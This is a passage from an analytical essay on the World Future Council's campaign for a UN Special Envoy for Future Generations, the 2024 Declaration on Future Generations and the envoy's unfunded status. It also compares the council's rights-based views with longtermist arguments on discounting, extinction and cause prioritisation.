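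By the time governments were preparing the summit, the council had changed its position. In its written input to the Pact for the Future, the summit's main agreement, the World Future Council fully supported the envoy and said that it had been advocating for this since 2007. However, Bradford's article shows that the council argued against the envoy in 2013. The council's claim is true only if "envoy" means any representative at the UN, and its history of the campaign also fails to distinguish clearly between the two posts. The history doesn't explain the change. The council probably accepted the envoy because no other post was on offer, which would be a good reason.

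### What the council asked for

In its input, the council asked not only for the envoy but also for representatives of future generations at regional, national and local level, with authority to review policy. The Declaration on Future Generations, which governments adopted with the Pact in September 2024, calls for better coordination within governments but not for such offices. The council also wanted a commitment to eliminate nuclear weapons by 2045, the UN's hundredth anniversary. In the Pact, governments restated the goal of eliminating them but set no date.

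The council did much better with its request for stronger legal obligations, for which it pointed to the campaign to take climate change to the International Court of Justice. The General Assembly had already asked the court for an advisory opinion in March 2023, on Vanuatu's initiative, after a campaign that Pacific law students began in 2019. In July 2025 the judges unanimously found that states have legal duties to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, under both general international law and climate treaties. A state that breaches these duties may have to pay compensation.

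The judges were more cautious about future generations. They treated intergenerational equity as a guide to interpreting existing rules, not as a source of obligations. Advisory opinions do not bind states, although national courts can rely on their reasoning. The opinion is still a firmer legal result than anything in the Pact. Vanuatu and the students did far more than the council to bring the case about.

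### From "rights" to "opportunity"

The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) is somewhat weaker than the *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations*, which appeared in March 2024, six months before the Declaration was adopted.

| Subject | Zero draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Past commitments | "our obligations to future generations" | "our pledge to future generations" |
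| Prosperity | Guarantee "the rights of future generations to thrive" | Ensure "the opportunity for future generations to thrive" |
| Health | Guarantee "the rights of future generations" to the highest standard of health | Protect the right to health and promote the well-being of present and future generations |
| Partnerships with outside groups | Fulfil the "needs, interests and rights" of future generations | Safeguard their "needs and interests" |
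| Climate | "Guarantee climate justice" | Act urgently on climate change, noting the importance "for some" of climate justice |
| UN help for governments | Support member states | Support states "upon their request" |
| Special Envoy | "Encourage the Secretary-General to appoint" one | "Take note of the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint" one |
| Review | A regular forum or meeting, a General Assembly agenda item, an annual report, or some combination | One high-level meeting and one report, in the Assembly session that opens in September 2028 |

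The changes to the lines on prosperity, health and partnerships all remove mentions of the rights of future generations, which the council wants to put into law. Ban's 2013 report described the philosophical objection that people who do not exist cannot possess anything, including rights. It also replied that living people can have duties to future generations even though nobody yet holds the corresponding right. The adopted wording lets governments accept a responsibility without taking a side on whether future people have rights. It also gives lawyers less to use in court, and Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* reported that legal experts wanted stronger language on rights.

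The General Assembly decided in 2001 that "take note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. But the zero draft did not guarantee an envoy either, since it listed the appointment as one of four measures joined by "and/or".

Not every change weakened the text. The adopted preamble speaks of "justice and equity" between generations where the zero draft had "responsibility", and the decision to hold the 2028 meeting is firm. According to the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations* (2024), governments fought over every sentence for months, so it is hard to tell which government insisted on which change.

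### How much the council contributed

The idea of a UN guardian is older than the council. The Brundtland commission proposed national ombudsmen for future generations in 1987, and Malta proposed a representative at the UN during the preparations for the 1992 Earth Summit, fifteen years before the council opened. Orellana and colleagues cite both proposals.

There is good evidence that the council mattered at Rio+20. Inter Press Service reported in June 2012 that it had championed the proposal for a High Commissioner and, with partner groups, had got it into the draft. That report relied on Vincent, who was not a neutral source. Ban's report gives the leading role to the children and youth group and to the Alliance for Future Generations, a campaign coalition.

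But the council's work and the youth group's are hard to separate. Vincent signed her article on Brazil's text as a council policy officer, and the same article describes her as "a youth activist from the UK". Ban's staff were also clearly working from material that the council had helped to produce. His report's list of proposed powers for a High Commissioner includes "public understanding and evidence" and "international agenda-setting and leadership". Both phrases are headings in the February 2012 outline, which Pearce co-wrote and the council helped to fund.

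There is much less evidence of the council's influence in 2024. The council says that its earlier campaign paved the way for *Our Common Agenda*. That is plausible, because Ban's report kept the subject on the UN's agenda, but Guterres took up an option that the council had opposed. His office then promoted the envoy for three years. Jamaica and the Netherlands led the negotiations on the Declaration and had to find wording that every government could accept.

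Many other groups were lobbying by then. In May, Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government (2024) published a detailed proposal for the envoy's role, which would be to promote the Declaration and bring national institutions together. *One big step closer to a UN Special Envoy on Future Generations*, from the World Federalist Movement (WFM-IGP), credits joint advocacy with getting the proposal noted in the Declaration. It lists submissions, meetings with friendly governments, the movement's own webinar, and an event the council organised at the summit. That event came too late to have much effect on the text.

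The zero draft already included the envoy, and the wording became weaker during the campaign. The campaigners may still have kept the paragraph from being deleted, since governments had removed the post altogether at Rio. Showing this would require drafts from the months in between, or testimony from delegates who had wanted to delete the paragraph and gave way.

### An envoy without a budget

For a few weeks the campaign seemed to have succeeded. In October 2024 Guy Ryder, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Policy, told a conference in Hamburg that Guterres intended to appoint the envoy "in the coming weeks", according to Tilbury's *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026). The council, whose working group attended, welcomed the news and mentioned its own and its partners' advocacy.

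No appointment followed. Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, reports that the member states' budget committee at the UN declined to fund the post in June 2025. The post was also missing from the proposed budget for 2026. UN staff had prepared the envoy's terms of reference and a budget proposal by July 2025. But according to the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, a page that tracks this part of the Declaration, the appointment is "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and the reforms under way. The main reform is UN80, a programme to cut costs and merge offices.

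Bradford's 2013 objection now looks stronger. Guterres could propose an envoy on his own authority, but he needed member states to pay for one, and they had only taken note of the idea. A mandate from the General Assembly would have made it more awkward for them to refuse, but it would not have guaranteed the money. Governments that would not endorse an envoy were also unlikely to create a High Commissioner.

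Supporters of the post have used the cuts to argue for it. United Nations University, the UN's research institute, suggested that an envoy could help governments judge the long-term effects of the UN's work, so that the reforms would be based on more than savings. On the Declaration's first anniversary, campaigners used the School of International Futures' *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* to call for an appointment before the end of 2025. Tilbury found that the post was still on hold in August 2026.

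Jamaica and the Netherlands have formed a Group of Friends of Future Generations, made up of member states that want the Declaration carried out. Guterres's office is to set up a network of officials across the UN's agencies who will be responsible for future generations. Tilbury thinks these routine arrangements may prove as important as an envoy. But they resemble the coordination between agencies that Bradford dismissed as the weakest of Ban's four options, and none of the officials would have the independence or public voice that the council wanted.

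Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. The Security Council had not agreed on his successor by 4 December, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), so nobody yet knows what the next Secretary-General will do about the envoy. Xinhua's *Security Council holds 8th straw poll on candidates for next UN chief* (2026) named the councillor María Fernanda Espinosa among the eight candidates in November. According to PassBlue's *Policy Profile*, she cites the Declaration in her plans for young people but also supports UN80 and "shrinking the UN responsibly". The profile lists no promise to fill the post.

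Espinosa was not among the front-runners in the tenth informal ballot on 30 November. Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice-president of Costa Rica, led with 11 of 15 votes, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), but two permanent members, who can each veto a candidate, voted against her. The secretary-general who takes office in January 2027 will have about twenty months to appoint an envoy before the review of the Declaration, and will have to ask the same member states to fund the post.

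## Where the council and longtermism agree and differ

While the council was lobbying the UN, philosophers, many of them at Oxford, were developing another case for people not yet born. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill defines longtermism as the view that improving the distant future is among the most important moral tasks of the present. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement MacAskill helped start as a graduate student. He told Publishers Weekly (*Future People Count*, 2022) that he had wanted to know how his time and money could do the most about the world's problems.

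The council does not appear to have taken a public position on longtermism, and the main longtermist texts do not discuss the council. A comparison has to start from what each side has written about the same questions.

### How longtermists count the future

The usual argument for longtermism is that people matter equally whenever they live, that a very large number of them may live in the future, and that we can affect how their lives go. The council would accept most of this, but it disagrees with longtermists about how much the number of future people should count.

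In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a more demanding version of longtermism. They argue that in today's most important decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They count the far future as starting about a century from now. The decisions they mean are how a society or a donor should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career a person should choose.

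"The Case for Strong Longtermism" gives three estimates of the number of future lives. The lowest, 100 trillion, assumes that humanity lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion people per century. The main estimate, a trillion trillion, allows for space settlement and conscious digital beings. The third is a million trillion.

Greaves and MacAskill compare long-term projects with insecticide-treated bednets, which prevent malaria and save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They start from a 1 in 22,000 chance that a pandemic causes human extinction in the next hundred years, and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that chance by a hundredth. Each $100 would then lower the risk of extinction by about 2 in 10 million billion. That saves an expected 0.02 lives if the future holds 100 trillion lives, slightly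 fewer than bednets save, and 200 million under their main estimate of the number of future lives.

| Expected lives saved or added per $100 | 100 trillion future lives | A million trillion | A trillion trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term effect only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
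| Making advanced AI safe | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The first column of estimates leaves out space settlement and digital minds, and in it only AI safety beats bednets. The AI figures are also the least certain. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. They say there is no hard quantitative evidence for such estimates. If both figures were 0.001 per cent, $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.001 lives, far fewer than the same money spent on bednets. Greaves and MacAskill think such low figures unreasonable, but they accept that this is contentious.

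### Whose rights does a policy violate?

The council starts from rights and trusteeship. Göpel calls the protection of the Earth a "sacred trust" for future generations and says nature has value in itself. When Gunasekera was appointed, the council described its mission as championing the "Rights of Future Generations and Nature". Longtermists more often add up expected welfare, although Greaves and MacAskill argue that people with other moral views should reach similar conclusions when the stakes are high enough.

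Appeals to the rights of future generations face the non-identity problem, which the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a government chooses cheap coal over conservation. Its choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later would be a different child. After two centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. If their lives are hard but still worth living, the choice of coal has not made any of them worse off, so it is unclear whose rights the government violated.

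A defender of rights can reply that a right guarantees a minimum, regardless of what would have happened otherwise. Someone without safe water lacks something she is entitled to, even if she owes her existence to the policy that polluted it. In *The future generation*, Burgers describes a case that fits this reply. The UN Human Rights Committee found that when Guatemala displaced Maya communities in the 1980s, it also violated the rights of their children and grandchildren. Some of those grandchildren would probably never have been born without the displacement, but they still grew up away from their communities' land.

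Burgers uses "non-identity problem" to mean that we don't know who future people will be or what they will think, but Parfit's puzzle would remain even if we knew. The reply from minimum rights also has limits, because people who are glad to be alive might waive those rights, and a policy that left their descendants comfortable instead of rich would not breach any minimum.

Another reply is that each generation may have duties, as a trustee, to whoever comes next, just as a school can have duties to next year's pupils before anyone knows who will enrol. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Duties to the future through an intergenerational equity lens* (2024), a paper by a group of UN agencies, takes this approach, citing the lawyer Edith Brown Weiss, and also calls future generations holders of rights. The difficulty is explaining how a policy can wrong a generation without wronging any of its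 members.

The council's support for the rights of nature avoids the problem in some cases. A river that exists today will probably still exist in 2200, so pollution can harm the same river. Göpel praises Ecuador's constitution for giving nature a right to exist and regenerate. However, rights of nature do not solve the problem for duties to people.

Adding up welfare avoids the non-identity problem because it compares how well people fare under each policy, whether or not they are the same people. But it implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish, which Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". It also implies that it is a loss when happy people are never born, a claim many philosophers reject.

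This disagreement matters most for human extinction. People who are never born cannot have their rights violated, so the council's case against extinction has to rest mainly on its harm to the living and to nature. Longtermists usually add the loss of every later generation. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that under some theories of welfare that loss is not bad either, since extinction leaves no one worse off. They reply that an AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship could leave a vast population living badly, which should still be bad under those theories.

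### What a dollar in 2200 is worth

Göpel's booklet takes an example of discounting from a newspaper article about the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change. Under the review's assumptions, yearly consumption per person would rise from $7,000 to $94,000 by 2200. The article asked whether it was ethical to transfer wealth from poorer people today to richer people in 2200.

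Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. Under a common version of this assumption, logarithmic utility, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. If people consume $7,000 a year today and $94,000 a year in 2200, an extra dollar in 2200 would count for about 7 cents today. It would count for less because people would be richer, not because they live later. If they consumed only $3,500 a year, an extra dollar would count twice as much as one today.

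Some economists also mark benefits down simply because they come later. At 1 per cent a year, this alone would leave about 15 cents of each dollar after 194 years, and the two markdowns together would leave about 1 cent.

Göpel calls the assumption of growth "undefended" and asks what our descendants will buy with $94,000 if no natural resources remain. This is a good question, because money cannot replace an extinct species and future people may be poorer than the review assumed. But two centuries of rising incomes give the assumption some support, and the financial crisis she cites against it is weak evidence about the next two centuries.

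Göpel also objects that cost-benefit analysis counts Bangladeshi lives for less than European ones, because Bangladeshis have less wealth to lose. Logarithmic utility would help correct this, since it gives more weight to a dollar lost by a poor person. But it also gives less weight to a dollar gained by a rich descendant, and Göpel cannot easily accept the first implication and reject the second unless she is right that growth will fail.

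Longtermists object to giving future wellbeing less weight simply because it comes later. Greaves and MacAskill say that nearly all moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting, and cite a survey in which 38 per cent of economists who specialise in discounting did too. They also admit that their argument would fail with even a modest discount rate. At 1 per cent a year, one life today would count as much as about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now. The 100 trillion future lives, spread evenly over a million years, would count as only about 10 billion. Spending $100 on AI safety would then save the equivalent of 0.01 lives, and bednets would again do better.

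### Ecology, poverty and extinction

The council's rule of seven generations reaches about 150 years ahead, and Göpel speaks of effects over "centuries". The council's horizon therefore ends soon after Greaves and MacAskill's far future begins. At ten billion births per century, 15 billion people would be born in those 150 years, or about one in 6,700 of the 100 trillion people in the lowest longtermist estimate.

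The council and longtermists worry about many of the same dangers. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, name nuclear weapons, climate change, biotechnology and AI as possible sources of existential catastrophe. The council has campaigned on nuclear weapons and climate change from its early years, but longtermists tend to rank these below AI and biotechnology. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, but only about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. These figures are his own judgements, and they leave out the suffering from a nuclear war or a hotter climate that humanity survives. That suffering is reason enough for the council to campaign against both.

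Greaves and MacAskill write that politicians almost never think hundreds of years ahead, except about climate change and nuclear waste. Both are among the council's main concerns. Göpel's booklet does not mention AI or engineered pathogens. The council also left the chapter on science and technology blank in its input to the Pact for the Future, but this is poor evidence of indifference, because it left the chapter on peace and security blank too, although it asked for nuclear disarmament in the same document.

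If the danger from AI is smaller than longtermists think, their priorities move closer to the council's. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes if the arguments for AI risk are weak. This part of the disagreement is factual, so evidence could settle it.

The disagreement over money would remain. Göpel contrasts world military spending of $1,339 billion in 2007 with the cost of meeting the UN's development goals, which she puts at $89 billion in one place and $135 billion in another. Governments could fund both development and long-term safety from the military budget. But a donor with $100 has to choose, and giving it to pandemic research means giving up the 0.025 lives that bednets would have saved.

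In one paper, the UN Chief Executives Board denies any trade-off between present and future needs, arguing that healthier and better educated people today will leave a better world. That is often true, but the Board later says in the same paper that governments must strike a balance between the two, which would be unnecessary if they never conflicted. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be a "surprising and suspicious convergence" if the best way to help people now were also the best way to help the far future.

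The two sides also differ on economic growth. Göpel wants to use the word "growth" only for developments that enhance life. MacAskill worries in *What We Owe the Future* that a long stagnation could leave humanity stuck with dangerous technology and without the means to protect itself. Longtermists also worry about the dangers of progress, because the science that produces vaccines could also produce engineered viruses.

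Longtermism has no fixed position on nuclear power, so longtermists can weigh it against fossil fuels, a comparison that Göpel's taboo forbids. One advantage of a taboo, however, is that interested parties cannot argue it away with optimistic estimates.

### Tiny chances and living people

Longtermist calculations can favour a tiny chance of a huge benefit over a smaller but certain one. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between certainly saving a thousand lives and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. They call this "fanaticism" and regard it as one of the more likely ways their argument could fail.

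Their main reply is that societies face much better odds. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and people wear helmets against far smaller risks. The reply is weaker for individuals because, by the same authors' calculation, a $10,000 donation might change the risk by only one in ten billion.

A second worry is that we may not know what will help. Greaves and MacAskill imagine medieval longtermists who, unaware of what science would achieve, tried to improve the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. The two philosophers reply that people can only act on the evidence they have. The worry applies less to the council's defence of clean water and fertile soil, which people will need in almost any future. But the council's position on nuclear power depends on a forecast about energy and waste that could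 be wrong.

Other critics worry about the rights of people alive today. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) recalls that effective altruism first focused on poverty in the global South and on farm animals. In *DevExplains*, an article for the development news site Devex, Lynch (2022) reports a concern that extreme longtermism could deprive living people of some of their social and civil rights.

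Greaves and MacAskill reject atrocities committed for the sake of the future. They argue that serious moral limits still apply, and that there is almost always a harmless way to do similar good. The council's answer is simpler because it claims rights for both the living and the unborn, but it is then hard to decide what to do when those rights conflict.

Some longtermists now defend a more modest position. Thorstad (2021) argues in *The scope of longtermism* that the view may hold for fewer decisions than its supporters suppose. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form, which does not by itself support large further investments in longtermist causes. A government could accept minimal longtermism, pay for pandemic defences and AI safety, and still spend most of its money on the council's causes.

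### Institutions that last

The council and longtermists agree most on political reform. In "Longtermist Institutional Reform" (2021), Tyler John and MacAskill blame short-sighted government partly on elections, as the council does. They propose research bodies inside government, assessments of how laws will affect future people, citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, and eventually a legislative chamber devoted to future generations. Such a chamber would have far more power than the council's guardian, who can at most delay or challenge decisions.

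Greaves and MacAskill also suggest a national investment fund that would save money until a good opportunity arose to help the far future. They treat a 2 per cent yearly risk of failure as pessimistic for such a fund, pointing to a Texas school fund that has existed since 1854. A fund with that risk would last about fifty years on average, whereas the four guardians that governments dismantled had lasted an average of five and a half years.

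The comparison is a little unfair, because the Texas fund pays for schools that living voters use, while guardians obstruct powerful interests. But a fund reserved for people in the distant future would also lack living beneficiaries to defend it. A government short of money would be tempted to spend it, just as Hungary's government was tempted to weaken its commissioner.

### Longtermists at the United Nations

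Lynch reports that Ord advised the UN on its strategy for the future, but does not link any proposal in *Our Common Agenda* to him. Longtermists did not invent the idea of the Special Envoy, since Ban Ki-moon had listed it as an option in 2013. UN officials distanced themselves from effective altruism, whose reputation had suffered when prosecutors charged one of its richest backers, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, with fraud. They told Lynch that concern for future people goes back to the UN Charter's pledge to save "succeeding generations from the scourge of war".

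Some United Nations wording resembles longtermist writing, but other groups use similar language. The first draft of the UN's *Pact for the Future* (2024) warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". The same paragraph also listed poverty, hunger and inequality, and disarmament campaigners had described nuclear weapons as a threat to human existence long before the term "longtermism" was coined. The UN's principles on future generations say that people deserve concern wherever and whenever they are born, a view shared by longtermists and human rights lawyers.

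In practice the UN has planned on a timescale closer to the council's, or shorter. One official told Lynch that the new Futures Lab, which assesses the long-term effects of policies, looks five to ten years ahead. The proposal to give the Trusteeship Council responsibility for future generations had failed by the end of 2022, after the United States and other key members of the Security Council objected to reopening the Charter.
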